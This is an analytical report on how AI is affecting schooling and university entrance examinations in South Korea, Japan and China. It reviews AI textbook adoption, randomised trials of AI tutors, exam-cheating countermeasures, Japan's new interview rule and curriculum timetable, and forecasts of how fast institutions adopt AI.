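Adoption did not always follow residents' politics, however. South Gyeongsang voted for Yoon in 2022, but only 10% of its schools chose the books. Gyeonggi, the populous province around Seoul, voted against him, yet 44% of its schools did. Adoption followed the superintendents' politics more closely, since South Gyeongsang had elected a progressive superintendent and Gyeonggi a conservative one. It is also hard to believe that the committees of more than 450 Daegu schools all reached the same decision without strong encouragement from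 the education office.

The KTU opposed the books nationwide, yet adoption in Daegu came close to 100%, so union opposition alone was not enough to keep them out of schools. The union probably has more influence where superintendents are progressive, so regional figures cannot fully separate its effect from theirs. Still, the figures suggest that local education offices strongly influenced whether schools adopted the books.

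The ministry may have tried to use money in the same way. A week before the launch, the KTU accused it of planning to cut special grants to regions where fewer than 15% of schools had adopted the books. Gwangju's superintendent said the plan included a 50% cut in the grant for digital tutors. The ministry denied any uniform cut and said it was adjusting budgets because tutors should go where schools used the books (The Asia Business Daily's *If AI Textbook Adoption Rate Is Low, Special Support Cut?* (2025)). Most schools had already chosen by then, so the dispute cannot explain much of the regional difference in adoption.

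### Did the books help with the Suneung?

Nobody knows whether the AI textbooks would have raised Suneung scores. The high school pupils who received them in March 2025 will not sit the exam until November 2027, and the ministry ran no pilot that could have measured their progress.

High schools, where the examination is closest, used the books least, and only 5.4% of their teachers kept using them. Among first-year pupils at adopting high schools, 72.8% never opened the English book and 71.0% never opened the mathematics book. The figure was slightly lower, at 67.9%, for informatics, which the Suneung does not test. Teachers' unwillingness to risk lesson time on an unproven tool in examined subjects could explain the lower figure, but the difference is small, and informatics teachers are probably more comfortable with software.

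Higher marks would have mattered to families. An April 2025 survey by the polling company Hankook Research, *사교육 이용 실태 및 AI 학습도구 활용 방안* (2025), found that 90% of parents were paying for private tuition. They spent an average of 810,000 won a month, enough to buy at least eight yearly subscriptions to an AI textbook, and their children received 11.2 hours of tuition a week. When asked for their two main reasons, 41% of these parents named school grades and 30% named entrance examinations. Among parents in their fifties, who are more likely to have teenagers, 47% named entrance examinations.

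The same poll found that 61% of adults were interested in AI learning tools. But families had no evidence that these books raised marks, and most were already paying for something they trusted more. If a publisher had shown a gain of even a few Suneung marks, parents would probably have worried much less about screens.

Hwang Geun-sik, who chairs the publishers' committee, warned that AI lessons would now be available only to families who could pay for them. This could happen with specialised software, but free chatbots make it less likely. *초등생 절반이 챗GPT 쓰는데…AI 교육은 여전히 '실과 한 단원'* (권, 2026) reports that 67.6% of South Korean teenagers surveyed in 2025 had used AI in the previous week.

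### Are unions the brake?

South Korea offers some support for the view that unions hold back AI in schools. The KTU and several civic groups sued the education minister in November 2024, and the ministry dropped compulsory adoption two months later. The union's survey also gave the Assembly a good argument against the textbooks.

But the union had many allies, including parents, superintendents and the largest party in the Assembly, and South Korean law did not allow teachers to strike. Teachers' organisations were also divided, and the Korean Federation of Teachers' Associations, a rival to the KTU, welcomed the ministry's spending on training. A larger share of teachers used AI in South Korea than the OECD average, so they were not hostile to it in general.

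The KTU helped to stop compulsory use of the AI textbooks, and the auditors later supported much of its case. They found that the ministry had never asked teachers, pupils or parents whether it should introduce the books or make them compulsory. They told it to run pilots before introducing new kinds of textbook. If the ministry had done this in 2023, the books would have launched later, but teachers might have wanted to use them.

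American evidence also counts against unions as the main cause of delay. Charter and private schools have more freedom and fewer unionised teachers than ordinary public schools, but they have integrated AI less. If union rules were the main obstacle, schools without them should be ahead. However, charter and private schools also differ from public schools in many other ways, and some private schools may avoid AI because parents want them to.

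Some American unions are trying to speed up training. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, one of the two big national unions, announced an academy to teach its members to use AI, with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. It aims to reach 400,000 educators in five years. The companies stand to gain from this, as Texas Instruments did when it paid for courses on graphing calculators, and a union that takes money from AI companies may find it harder to criticise their products. Still, the academy offers teachers training, which South Korea's ministry promised but, according to nearly everyone the KTU asked, did not deliver.

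Unions can probably delay compulsory tools, especially where they can bargain over workload or have allies in parliament. They have much less influence over whether a teacher plans lessons with a chatbot at home. They also do not write the Suneung or the Common Test, so a ministry with the full support of its teachers would still have to decide what those examinations should contain.

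## Trials of AI tutors: whether they raise marks

Families preparing for an entrance examination have good reason to pay for anything that reliably raises marks. South Korea introduced its AI textbooks without evidence that they raised marks, but researchers have tested other AI tutors in randomised trials. These trials assign the tutor to pupils or classes at random, so a later difference in marks is probably due to the tutor and not to keener pupils choosing it.

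Candidates sit entrance examinations without AI, so they need to do well without the tutor. Most trials report this unaided performance in standard deviations. A gain of 0.25 standard deviations would raise a Japanese pupil's deviation score from 50 to 52.5, moving the pupil from the middle of the group to ahead of about 60% of it.

### Hints and answers in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the earliest large trials, run in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some used a plain chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, others used a version that gave hints but held back the answers, and the rest practised without AI. All the pupils then took a test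 without AI.

KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with the plain chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than pupils without AI, but scored 17% worse in the test. Pupils with the guarded tutor solved 127% more practice problems and did no better or worse in the test. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) gives the two test results as −0.19 and −0.01 standard deviations.

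Both tools would have impressed a parent watching the practice sessions, but neither raised marks. The pupils did not notice this either, as those who used the chatbot did not think they had learned less. But the pupils had only six hours to learn to study with a new tool, and GPT-4 was much weaker than today's free chatbots. Better models explain more reliably but are also better at doing the pupil's work.

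### A gain in Sierra Leone and a smaller one in Tennessee

The Sierra Leone trial had much better results. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the trial, which involved 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes at 12 junior secondary schools. For eight weeks, half the classes used Google's Gemini chatbot in half their lessons, in a mode that guides pupils with questions. The other classes had ordinary lessons. Teachers planned each Gemini session, put pupils in pairs at a tablet or computer and led a discussion afterwards.

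The Gemini classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on a test written by an outside organisation, though the true effect could plausibly be from 0.03 to 0.49. Pupils who started out stronger gained more. The reported figures imply a gain of about 0.45 for a pupil who started one standard deviation above average, and about 0.06 for a pupil who started one standard deviation below.

That pattern is encouraging for applicants to selective universities, who are mostly strong pupils. But Google tested its own product, and did so in a country where qualified teachers are scarce. A pupil in Seoul or Tokyo who already has a good teacher and attends a cram school would probably gain less from the same sessions.

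Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. Within each school, some grades were randomly assigned to use Khan Academy, an online practice site, with its AI tutor Khanmigo in the daily remedial sessions for pupils who were behind in mathematics. The other grades kept their usual sessions, some of which already used practice software without a chatbot.

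Over a school year, the programme raised marks by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations, less than one point on the Japanese scale. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, who founded the organisation that makes the tutor, prefers the estimate of 0.14 for pupils who took part for a full year. AI may have contributed little even to that larger gain, because earlier research suggests that the same amount of practice on Khan Academy without Khanmigo brings similar gains.

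Most pupils made little use of the tutor, though they could open it with one click. Nearly all tried it, but the typical pupil messaged it on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tool is ready to tutor keen pupils, but that most pupils do not use it as a tutor. Candidates for a competitive examination are likely to be keener than pupils in a compulsory remedial session, so the tutor may be able to help them more than the Tennessee result suggests.

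### Opposite results at universities

Several trials have used the real course marks of university students, who are closer in age to entrance examination candidates. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,379 undergraduates taught by 30 instructors at a large American public university. Some instructors, chosen at random, added an AI tutor to their course website. The tutor ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and used course materials that the instructor selected.

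Among classes in the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in those where students had the tutor. Across all courses the difference was 0.29 standard deviations, with weaker statistical support. Students with the tutor also participated much less in online discussions, assignments and quizzes. Liu and colleagues found that about 74% of requests to the tutor were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% were for practice or test preparation, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on the student's own work.

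These were final grades, not marks in a common examination. If instructors gave credit for quizzes and assignments, students who skipped them could have got lower grades without knowing less. Students in the other classes could presumably use ordinary chatbots too, so the trial measured the effect of adding an official tutor, not the effect of AI in general.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports the opposite result. Instructors designed their own uses of AI, and their students gained 0.32 standard deviations, mostly in supervised examinations on paper. Plausible effects ranged widely, from 0.06 to 0.59. Supervised examinations are a better guide to entrance examination results than final grades are, which is a reason to give this trial more weight.

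*Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) reports a trial in Chile that comes closest to isolating the effect of how students use AI. Gallegos gave econometrics students an AI assistant built for their course. Encouraging students to use it before the midterm increased use but did not raise marks. Before the final examination, some students instead received guidance on using it to check their assumptions and find mistakes in their reasoning. They scored 0.22 standard deviations higher, mostly on questions that needed written reasoning, according to J-PAL's *Guiding College Students’ AI use Improves Learning*.

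| Setting | How pupils or students used AI | Comparison | Effect on marks, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish high school | Plain chatbot that gave answers | Practice without AI | −0.19 |
| Turkish high school | Tutor that gave hints | Practice without AI | −0.01 |
| Sierra Leone, junior secondary | In pairs, in lessons led by a teacher | Ordinary lessons | +0.26 |
| Tennessee middle schools | Seldom, in remedial sessions | Usual remedial sessions | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
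| American public university | When they chose, mostly for information and solutions | Same course without the tutor | −0.37 |
| 19 universities | As their instructors had designed | Classes without it | +0.32 |
| Chilean university | With guidance on checking their reasoning | Same assistant without guidance | +0.22 |

### Why the results differ

The table suggests that AI helps when an adult has planned how pupils will use it. Teachers ran the sessions in Sierra Leone, and instructors planned its use at the 19 universities. Oreopoulos and Low also cite a trial in Ghana, where pupils who used an AI mathematics tutor in two school sessions a week gained about 0.36 standard deviations. But planning isn't always enough, since the American instructors whose students lost marks had also chosen the tutor's materials and could set it to tutor students rather than just give answers.

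Supervision does not help much if pupils barely use the tool. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two trials of an AI literacy tutor in elementary schools. Among pupils who worked without a human tutor, nearly half never opened it despite having time set aside, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. Adding a human tutor to encourage pupils raised use by only one to four minutes. In Sierra Leone, by contrast, classes averaged about 15 hours over the trial.

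Withholding answers prevented harm in Turkey, but it does not seem necessary everywhere. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), 334 university students studied economics texts for a paid test. An AI tutor raised their scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students who could use it from the start did better than those who had to read alone first. Contractor and Reyes found that ordinary chatbots produced a gain of 0.27 standard deviations when undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic, and the gain lasted at least a week.

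Both groups were learning from reading, where a good explanation saves time without removing the need to think. The Turkish pupils were practising problems, and a pupil who is given the answer misses the practice. Pupils prepare for mathematics and science papers largely by solving such problems, so the Turkish result is probably the more relevant warning for examination candidates.

The effect of AI tutoring may depend most on what happens after a pupil makes a mistake. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) compared AI help with ordinary practice software among more than 6,000 middle school pupils. AI help made pupils more likely to get the next question right. In a later test, results were most promising when pupils also had to get several questions right in a row before moving on, although even those gains were only marginally statistically significant.

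An average across trials would hide these differences, and averages have already misled people. Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026) reports the retraction of a meta-analysis that had found a gain of 0.867 standard deviations in learning. Critics found that its own data implied a gain of about 0.5 and that it included small and badly controlled studies. Meta-analyses of calculators, by contrast, broadly agreed that older pupils did not lose their paper-and-pencil skills.

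### Marks in China's entrance examinations

In the trials, pupils or teachers use an assigned tool, whereas most exam candidates choose their own. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 secondary pupils in a county in central China, where about 80% had started using AI by June 2025. They compared changes in marks between pupils who started using AI and those who never did, without randomly assigning pupils to either group.

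After six months, AI users' homework scores were 18% higher and each assignment took them about 45 minutes instead of 64, but their marks in monthly closed-book examinations were 20% lower. Users also scored about 7% lower on average in the gaokao and in the zhongkao, the entrance examination for senior high schools. Among pupils who had used AI for at least two years, the estimated losses were 18% in the gaokao and 24% in the zhongkao.

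The direction of these effects is more credible than their size. In mathematics, the loss in monthly examinations was 0.84 standard deviations, more than four times the loss from the plain chatbot in Turkey, although pupils' total weekly study time had fallen by only 5–6%. Some pupils may have started copying homework from AI because they were already losing interest in school. Strömberg and colleagues reply that marks almost never fell this far among pupils who did not use AI. They had only one or two entrance examination results per pupil, so they could not check whether the groups' marks in those examinations were already diverging.

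After more than five months of use, 81% of AI users were finishing homework faster than the quickest pupils without AI, which suggests that they were copying answers. This probably explains at least part of the loss, because users who spent as long on homework as pupils without AI got similar examination marks.

The Chinese data only weakly support the idea that an approaching examination discourages pupils from using AI to do their work. Final-year pupils were less likely to take up AI, and older pupils' marks fell less than younger ones', perhaps because schools supervised them more closely. But most users seem to have let AI do their homework even though the gaokao would decide whether they got into university. Marks fell most among pupils who had the best marks before using AI, and these pupils had the best chance of entering a famous university.

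Families may not realise what is happening, because homework marks rise at first and examination marks fall gradually. Each teacher sees only one subject, where a fall of this size is less unusual. But the loss after five months of use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% in mid-2025, so pupils or teachers may slowly be learning to use AI better.

### What candidates and cram schools are likely to buy

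Even a moderate gain in marks would help a candidate competing for a university place. If a university takes the top tenth of candidates and marks follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.25 standard deviations would move a candidate from ahead of 85% of the others to ahead of about 90%, enough to get in. If every rival gained as much, the candidate would still be ahead of only 85%.

*StudentBench* (2026) is the trial closest to this market. It randomly assigned students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutoring for the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate courses. Students learned about as much from AI as from people, though the trial counted learning gains within 0.25 standard deviations of each other as equivalent, which is a generous margin. Even so, many South Korean parents, who already spend heavily on tuition, would probably accept slightly worse teaching from an AI tutor at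 a small fraction of the price.

Cram schools are well placed to use AI in the ways that worked in the trials because they have fixed hours, staff who can watch what pupils do, and pupils who come to raise their marks. South Korean pupils with paid tuition get nearly as many hours of it in one week as pupils in the Sierra Leone trial were asked to do in eight weeks.

AI could also let each cram school tutor help more pupils. In five British secondary schools, an AI model drafted messages to pupils and human tutors checked them before sending. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that the tutors approved the vast majority of the messages without changes. Oreopoulos and Low report that pupils did at least as well under this arrangement as with human tutors alone. They also cite a trial in which AI suggestions to human tutors raised pupils' mastery of topics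 by four percentage points. The gains were largest among pupils of the least experienced tutors, so cram schools that employ university students part-time might benefit most.

Candidates will probably keep using free chatbots whether or not their marks improve, because the tools save time and make homework look better. Demand for paid AI tutoring should depend more on results, and evidence that it raises marks is still thin. None of these trials measured admission to a selective university, and most lasted weeks or months, while candidates prepare for years. A large cram school could learn more by giving an AI tutor to a random half of its classes and comparing the two halves' entrance examination marks. If the tutor worked, the school might advertise its pupils' university places but keep the method from competitors.

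## Examination authorities since 2023: bans, interviews, computers and new curricula

Authorities can respond to AI by protecting examinations from it, moving them to computers, changing what they test, or letting candidates use AI in them. Authorities in Japan and South Korea have mostly chosen protective measures, which can take effect within weeks or months. A new Japanese curriculum written with AI in mind will probably not affect the Common Test until 2035.

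### Smart glasses in South Korea's essay examinations

Many South Korean universities set their own essay examinations, and 36 planned to hold them after the November 2026 Suneung. Yi (2026) reports in *Universities tighten rules to curb AI cheating on weekend essay exams* that Yonsei University and the University of Seoul had incidents involving AI-enabled smart glasses in October. Such glasses can photograph a question, send it to a chatbot and let the wearer read or hear the answer.

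Fourteen universities held essay examinations on the weekend of 21 November. Some checked candidates' glasses, restricted personal pens and covered clothing that could hide a camera. *How AI cheating fears are reshaping college entrance exams* (Jung, 2026) describes disposable aprons at Kyung Hee University and stickers over buttons at Kyungpook National University. Metal detectors were also used.

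The universities did all this within about a month of the incidents. They could act quickly because honest candidates had nothing new to study and no ministry had to approve a new syllabus. The effort also suggests they still value essays written without AI, even though a chatbot can write a good one.

The national essay paper that South Korea's government is considering for the Suneung would need similar checks at every test centre. The present multiple-choice papers may be even more vulnerable to cheating, because a candidate with hidden smart glasses needs only one number per question rather than a whole essay to copy out. Smaller devices will make the checks harder, so universities will probably have to keep revising them.

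### Applications that a chatbot can write

Universities cannot search an applicant who is writing at home. This matters in Japan because only 45.6% of the 651,138 students who entered university in 2026 came through general selection, the route based mainly on examinations, according to 日本時事新聞's *大学入学者、一般選抜は45.6％ 私立は37.7％で推薦と並ぶ 令和8年度* (2026). At private universities the share was 37.7%.

High schools recommended another 33.4% of entrants. The remaining 21.0% came through comprehensive selection, which replaced the admissions-office route. That share is more than twice the 9% that Samuell reported for the older route. Part of the increase may reflect changed definitions, because the ministry has since moved separate categories, such as those for adults and pupils returning from abroad, into the main routes.

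Both early routes use documents that a chatbot can write, such as statements of purpose. *大学入学者選抜と生成AI* (木村, 2025) reports that in August 2024, 42.5% of first-year students at Kyushu Institute of Technology said they had used generative AI before entering university. They may not have used it in their applications, but the figure is surely higher now. Teachers have little chance of noticing AI-written text. In a November 2026 column, 西岡 describes pupils who tell the AI to write like a junior high school student, and teachers who admit they can no longer spot the resulting text.

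The education ministry has left the rules on AI in applications to each university. A ministry slide from August 2025 recommends that these rules match the university's policy on AI in teaching. The slide's anonymous examples differ sharply. One university asks applicants to think for themselves but promises that using AI will not affect their marks. Another does not count AI-generated work as the applicant's own and bans it unless the instructions for a particular admissions route allow it.

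The first policy comes closest of these decisions to allowing AI in admissions, although it covers only paperwork. Its advantage is that the university can keep its promise, whereas the ban penalises applicants who obey it if the university cannot catch those who don't. However, the university with the ban has left room for a route that openly judges what applicants can make with AI, which would be a much bigger change than tolerating AI in a statement of purpose.

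### Compulsory interviews in Japan

On 27 May 2026 the education ministry made interviews compulsory in both early routes, starting with students who enter in April 2027. Under the ministry's notice, universities that cannot add interviews to an existing route in time have until 2029 admissions. They may also skip the interview for applicants who come through a closed arrangement with their high school and promise to enrol. Debates, presentations and oral questioning count as interviews.

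The South Korean newspaper 이데일리 connected the rule to generative AI, since an interviewer can check an applicant's ability directly. But the ministry gave a different reason. For 2026 admissions, it had begun to let universities hold subject tests before 1 February in these routes if they also assessed applicants carefully in other ways. Some universities then based their decisions almost entirely on the tests. 大学入学者選抜協議会, the council in which universities and high schools agree on admissions rules, told university presidents that this was very regrettable. The council did not want admissions to interfere with high school teaching.

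The details of the rules also suggest that AI was not the main concern. Supervised written tests are among the assessments that AI threatens least, yet the ministry told universities not to let them make up most of the mark. It also required universities to use documents written by the applicant in comprehensive selection, which it had previously only encouraged, according to 旺文社 教育情報センター. These documents include statements of purpose, which applicants can have a chatbot write.

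Whatever the motive, interviews make those statements more informative. An applicant who cannot explain the project in the statement probably did not do much of it. The ministry permits online interviews, but these offer weaker protection because an applicant at home could read a chatbot's answers from a second screen. The ministry's notice added guidance on online tests and identity checks, and 旺文社 教育情報センター reports that the section on misconduct now covers false application documents and impersonation as well as cheating in the examination hall.

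Universities cannot meet the requirement with an interview conducted by an AI system or with a written questionnaire. According to 文部科学省's *令和9年度大学入学者選抜実施要項（令和８年５月27日付け）等に関するＱ＆Ａ* (2026), assessors must judge the applicant themselves, and the applicant must respond immediately to their questions. The ministry also expects each university to arrange for more than one assessor.

This means interviews take a lot of staff time. If 1,000 applicants each spend fifteen minutes with two assessors, the university needs 500 hours of staff time for the interviews alone, plus time to read documents and discuss borderline cases. A multiple-choice test for the same applicants needs a few invigilators and a machine to mark it.

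Some universities have decided that the early tests are no longer worthwhile. 千葉日報 reported that by 2 July, Seikei University in Tokyo had cancelled a comprehensive route with an academic test that it had planned for 2027. In November, 이데일리 reported that one university after another was abolishing or shrinking such routes. The interview rule will have strengthened the ordinary entrance examination if universities move these places to general selection, but it will have further weakened written examinations if they fill the places through interviews.

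National and public universities were already moving slowly towards the early routes. According to *国公立大の募集13万1325人、総合型・推薦が拡大 令和9年度入試の概要* (春夏冬, 2026), their plans for 2027 add 664 places to comprehensive selection and 547 to recommendation, and cut about 700 from general selection. General selection still has 74% of the places, a much larger share than at private universities, so pupils who want to enter a national university have good reason to keep preparing for written papers.

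Interviews are also spreading within general selection. The number of national and public faculties that include one rose from 302 to 315, nearly half of the total, while the number that set an essay fell from 266 to 262. These changes are small, and medical and other faculties may interview for reasons unrelated to AI. Supervised essays also prevent applicants from using chatbots, but the figures give no sign that universities are adopting them for that reason.

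### Entrance tests on computers

A few Japanese universities now hold entrance tests on computers. The national University of Electro-Communications and the private Soka University have already done so, according to *実施会場の拡大や常時受験も､紙と鉛筆からパソコンに代替するだけではない｢CBT｣で変わる大学入試* (田嶋, 2026). Josai University, a private institution near Tokyo, will use computers for its main general examination starting with 2027 admissions.

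Josai's reason is access. An admissions official told 田嶋 that computers let the university offer up to 200 test sites across all 47 prefectures, which would be impossible on paper. Prometric, a test provider, adds that there are no question booklets to lose and that examiners can use video. None of this requires the test to measure different skills, and candidates at a supervised site can't use AI any more easily than they can on paper.

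Computers would make it easier to give every candidate the same limited tool, and could also let universities hold the test on different days. Universities would then need many more questions, because early candidates could pass theirs on to later ones. Universities would also have to make sure scores from different sets of questions were comparable.

AI might help to write those questions. University staff spend a lot of time writing them, and mistakes still occur in the questions and the marking. In the 2025 fiscal year the ministry funded a project on using generative AI in admissions work, led by Saga University with Tohoku and Kansai universities. The project aims to find out where AI can help without making admissions less fair, and to produce guidelines for other universities. It is a small feasibility study, with a budget of about 10 million yen.

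In both this project and the interview rule, the ministry seems more willing to let AI help with work that staff can check than to let it judge applicants. Teachers still decide the final mark in Seoul's trial of AI marking.

### A curriculum revised for AI

Japan revises its national curriculum about once every ten years. On 31 August 2026 an expert group of 中央教育審議会, the council that advises the education ministry, discussed a draft of the next version. The council expects to make its recommendations this winter.

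The draft calls for pupils to learn the basics of how AI works, how it affects human thinking and how to judge what they see in the media, according to News On Japan's *Japan Overhauls School Curriculum for AI Age*. Primary schools would teach about information in the existing integrated studies period. Junior high schools would get a new subject, provisionally called Information and Technology. Information classes should begin in fiscal 2028 (which, like the school year, starts in April), two years before primary schools introduce the whole curriculum.

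Primary and junior high schools could also cut the lessons in a subject by up to about 15%. A subject with 140 lessons a year could lose 21 of them, and the school could use the time to help individual pupils or train teachers. This might ease the lack of time that seems to keep Japanese teachers from learning to use AI. But junior high school pupils take entrance examinations for high school, so schools may hesitate to cut many lessons from an examined subject.

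The plans for individual subjects show more clearly how officials think AI changes the value of what schools already teach. In the August 2026 summary of the subject working groups' drafts, the Japanese-language group notes that 15-year-olds read extremely well by international standards but struggle to express their own ideas. It treats generative AI as a reason to teach students to argue persuasively, hold a dialogue and work out ideas with other people.

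Another draft on 7 December covered Japanese, mathematics, science and social studies. Jiji Press's *Japan to Revamp School Curricula for AI Era* (2026) reports that the changes are meant to give pupils solid knowledge so they can solve problems and judge whether information is accurate. An official also expected children to live longer and change direction more often, and to need this knowledge to choose their own paths.

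AI can already write persuasively and reproduce the content of all these subjects, but the drafters have not concluded that pupils need to learn less of them. They want pupils to know enough to check AI's output and to speak for themselves. This position is reasonable but also convenient, since the drafters don't have to remove anything that teachers and publishers want to keep.

It also creates a problem for the Common Test. Testing whether half a million candidates can hold a persuasive dialogue is much harder than asking them whether a statement is accurate, which a machine can mark. Japan has already abandoned both speaking tests and written answers in its national examination. If the Common Test leaves out the new emphasis on expression, high schools may spend little time on it.

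### When the Common Test could follow

Under the ministry's July 2026 timetable, high schools are the last to adopt the new curriculum. Junior high schools introduce it in fiscal 2031, and high schools phase it in one year group at a time, starting with pupils who enter in April 2032. Those pupils finish their third year in March 2035, so the first Common Test based on their curriculum would be in January 2035.

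The 2035 date is inferred from the previous cycle, because the ministry has not announced when the examination will change. In that cycle, pupils who entered high school in April 2022 were the first to sit the revised Common Test, in January 2025. A chart for university staff by 進研アド, an education company, shows this sequence, and the ministry's June 2024 notice confirms that the first announcement came in July 2021.

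| Step | Previous cycle | Next cycle | Status of the next date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry announces changes to the examination | July 2021 | July 2031 | Inferred |
| First pupils start the new high school curriculum | April 2022 | April 2032 | On the ministry's timetable |
| Ministry issues the detailed admissions rules | June 2024 | June 2034 | Inferred |
| First Common Test on the new curriculum | January 2025 | January 2035 | Inferred |

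Pupils now in the fourth year of primary school would sit this examination if they do not repeat or skip a year. Older pupils may have information classes from 2028 but would still take the present version of the Common Test.

When the ministry presented the timetable in April 2026, it said that it had simply assumed the same spacing as last time and that the plan might change. If the high school curriculum were introduced a year late, the examination would probably be delayed by a year as well. Schools could also start some of the new content early, and the ministry is still deciding what that might include.

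January 2035 would be ten years after AI first did well enough on the Common Test to be competitive at the University of Tokyo. Most of that delay comes from the ten-year curriculum cycle. The notice rule is much less restrictive. Universities must give about two years' warning before adding, removing or changing an examined subject, and for other changes the ministry asks only that they tell applicants as early as possible.

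Examiners could therefore bring AI into the present subjects well before 2035. The Informatics paper is the obvious place to start. More than 65% of Common Test candidates take it, according to an interview with the head of the ministry's admissions office in 進研アド's magazine Between. That is more than 300,000 people a year. A machine-marked question about a chatbot's mistakes would reach all of them without requiring a new subject. There is no sign yet that anyone has decided to set one.

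### More supervision, or different skills?

These decisions bear on two opposing views of how AI affects entrance examinations. The first is that AI makes anything pupils write at home unreliable, so universities will depend more on examinations they can supervise. The second is that AI does the examined tasks so well that the skills lose their value, so authorities will have to test something else.

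| Decision | Decided | Takes effect | Account it fits better |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean universities tighten checks at essay examinations | By November 2026 | November 2026 | More supervision |
| Japan requires interviews in early routes | May 2026 | 2027 admissions, or by 2029 for some existing routes | More supervision, though AI was not the stated reason |
| Josai University moves its main test to computers | By July 2026 | 2027 admissions | Neither |
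| Japan adds information classes | Draft, August 2026 | Fiscal 2028 | Different skills |
| Japan revises the high school curriculum | Still in draft | April 2032 entrants, with the Common Test probably in 2035 | Partly different skills |

The first account describes well what happens inside the examination hall. South Korean universities responded to smart glasses by buying aprons, not by asking whether essays still mattered. The accountancy body that moved its remote examinations into test centres made a similar choice.

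It is less successful at explaining how Japanese universities choose their students. If AI were pushing them back to written examinations, general selection should have stopped shrinking by now. Instead, fewer than half of entrants now come through it, and national and public universities plan to cut it again in 2027. Private universities may care more about securing students early than about chatbot-written statements. The interview rule also suggests that an authority that distrusts homework can assess students in a supervised conversation instead of returning to a written paper.

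The curriculum draft is the best evidence for the second account, since the council explicitly cites AI as a reason to teach new content. But the draft mostly adds to existing subjects and doesn't remove them. AI hasn't noticeably sped up the revision either. Except for the information classes, the ministry is keeping the same interval between revisions as it did before chatbots existed. If officials thought AI had made the present examination worthless, they could use the two-year rule to change its subjects by about 2029.

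South Korea's president has been more impatient, and the proposal for essay questions in the Suneung would change what the exam tests. But the proposal fits the second account only in part, because AI has also mastered essay writing. It makes more sense as an attempt to measure thinking that multiple-choice questions miss, whether or not AI can do that thinking too.

Both accounts could be right at different times. Supervision protects the ranking of candidates that universities need every year, while doubts about the value of the tested skills build up more slowly among employers and pupils. But successful supervision may also delay changes to what the examination tests. Families who see that the examination is the only part of admissions a chatbot cannot fake will probably trust it more, which would make it harder for a ministry to persuade them to accept a new one.

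## Forecasting: from past lags to an estimate for AI

Under Japan's timetable, the first Common Test based on the new curriculum would be in January 2035. A forecast has to allow for plans that fail, as the English-testing reform did. It also depends on how well delays with older technologies predict delays with AI, and people who study AI disagree about that.

### Why AI might spread slowly, or quickly

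In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's large economic and social effects will take decades. They compare AI to electricity and expect those effects to be profound, but they think a better model changes little until people build products with it, learn to use them and reorganise their work around them.

In a World Bank conference talk titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan described four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals start using them, and organisations, laws and norms adapt. Each stage has its own speed limits. Narayanan noted that 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Entrance examinations belong to the last stage, where the limits are hardest to predict. In a September 2025 post on their newsletter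 of the same name, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that users tend to change slowly but predictably, while institutional reform is much more uncertain. Their example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks are obvious.

The best-known reply is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The project's members wrote AI 2027, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. They think Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, when the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that wants software to predict sepsis must hold meetings, pay millions of dollars and train its doctors. A doctor who wants a second opinion can type a treatment plan into ChatGPT, and in one study 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions. The project also expects very advanced AI to help its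 developers persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape.

Narayanan and Kapoor interpret such surveys differently. The American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but it counted software that transcribes dictated notes as AI. Only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

Schools have had both kinds of adoption. South Korea's AI textbooks resembled the sepsis software, and pupils who open a chatbot at home resemble the doctor. The AI Futures Project's argument fits those pupils well, but it fits a national examination much less well, because everyone follows the same rules and even the boldest candidate cannot bring in a chatbot. The pace of adoption there depends more on the most cautious of the people whose consent the ministry needs.

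*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a more general version of the reply, that older technologies are a poor precedent for systems that can speed up their own integration. AI could speed up parts of an examination reform by drafting questions, simulating candidates and marking trial answers. But it cannot shorten a three-year high school course, and families would probably resist a reform that gave them less notice.

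Recent evidence from workplaces mostly fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. In November 2026, economists told Kevin Warsh that firms, not the technology, determine how quickly AI is adopted and that its use was "wide but shallow", according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026). *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of companies' use of ChatGPT, concludes that adoption is only the beginning of deployment. But the pace varies a lot by occupation. Coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and experts disagree about whether other fields will catch up quickly.

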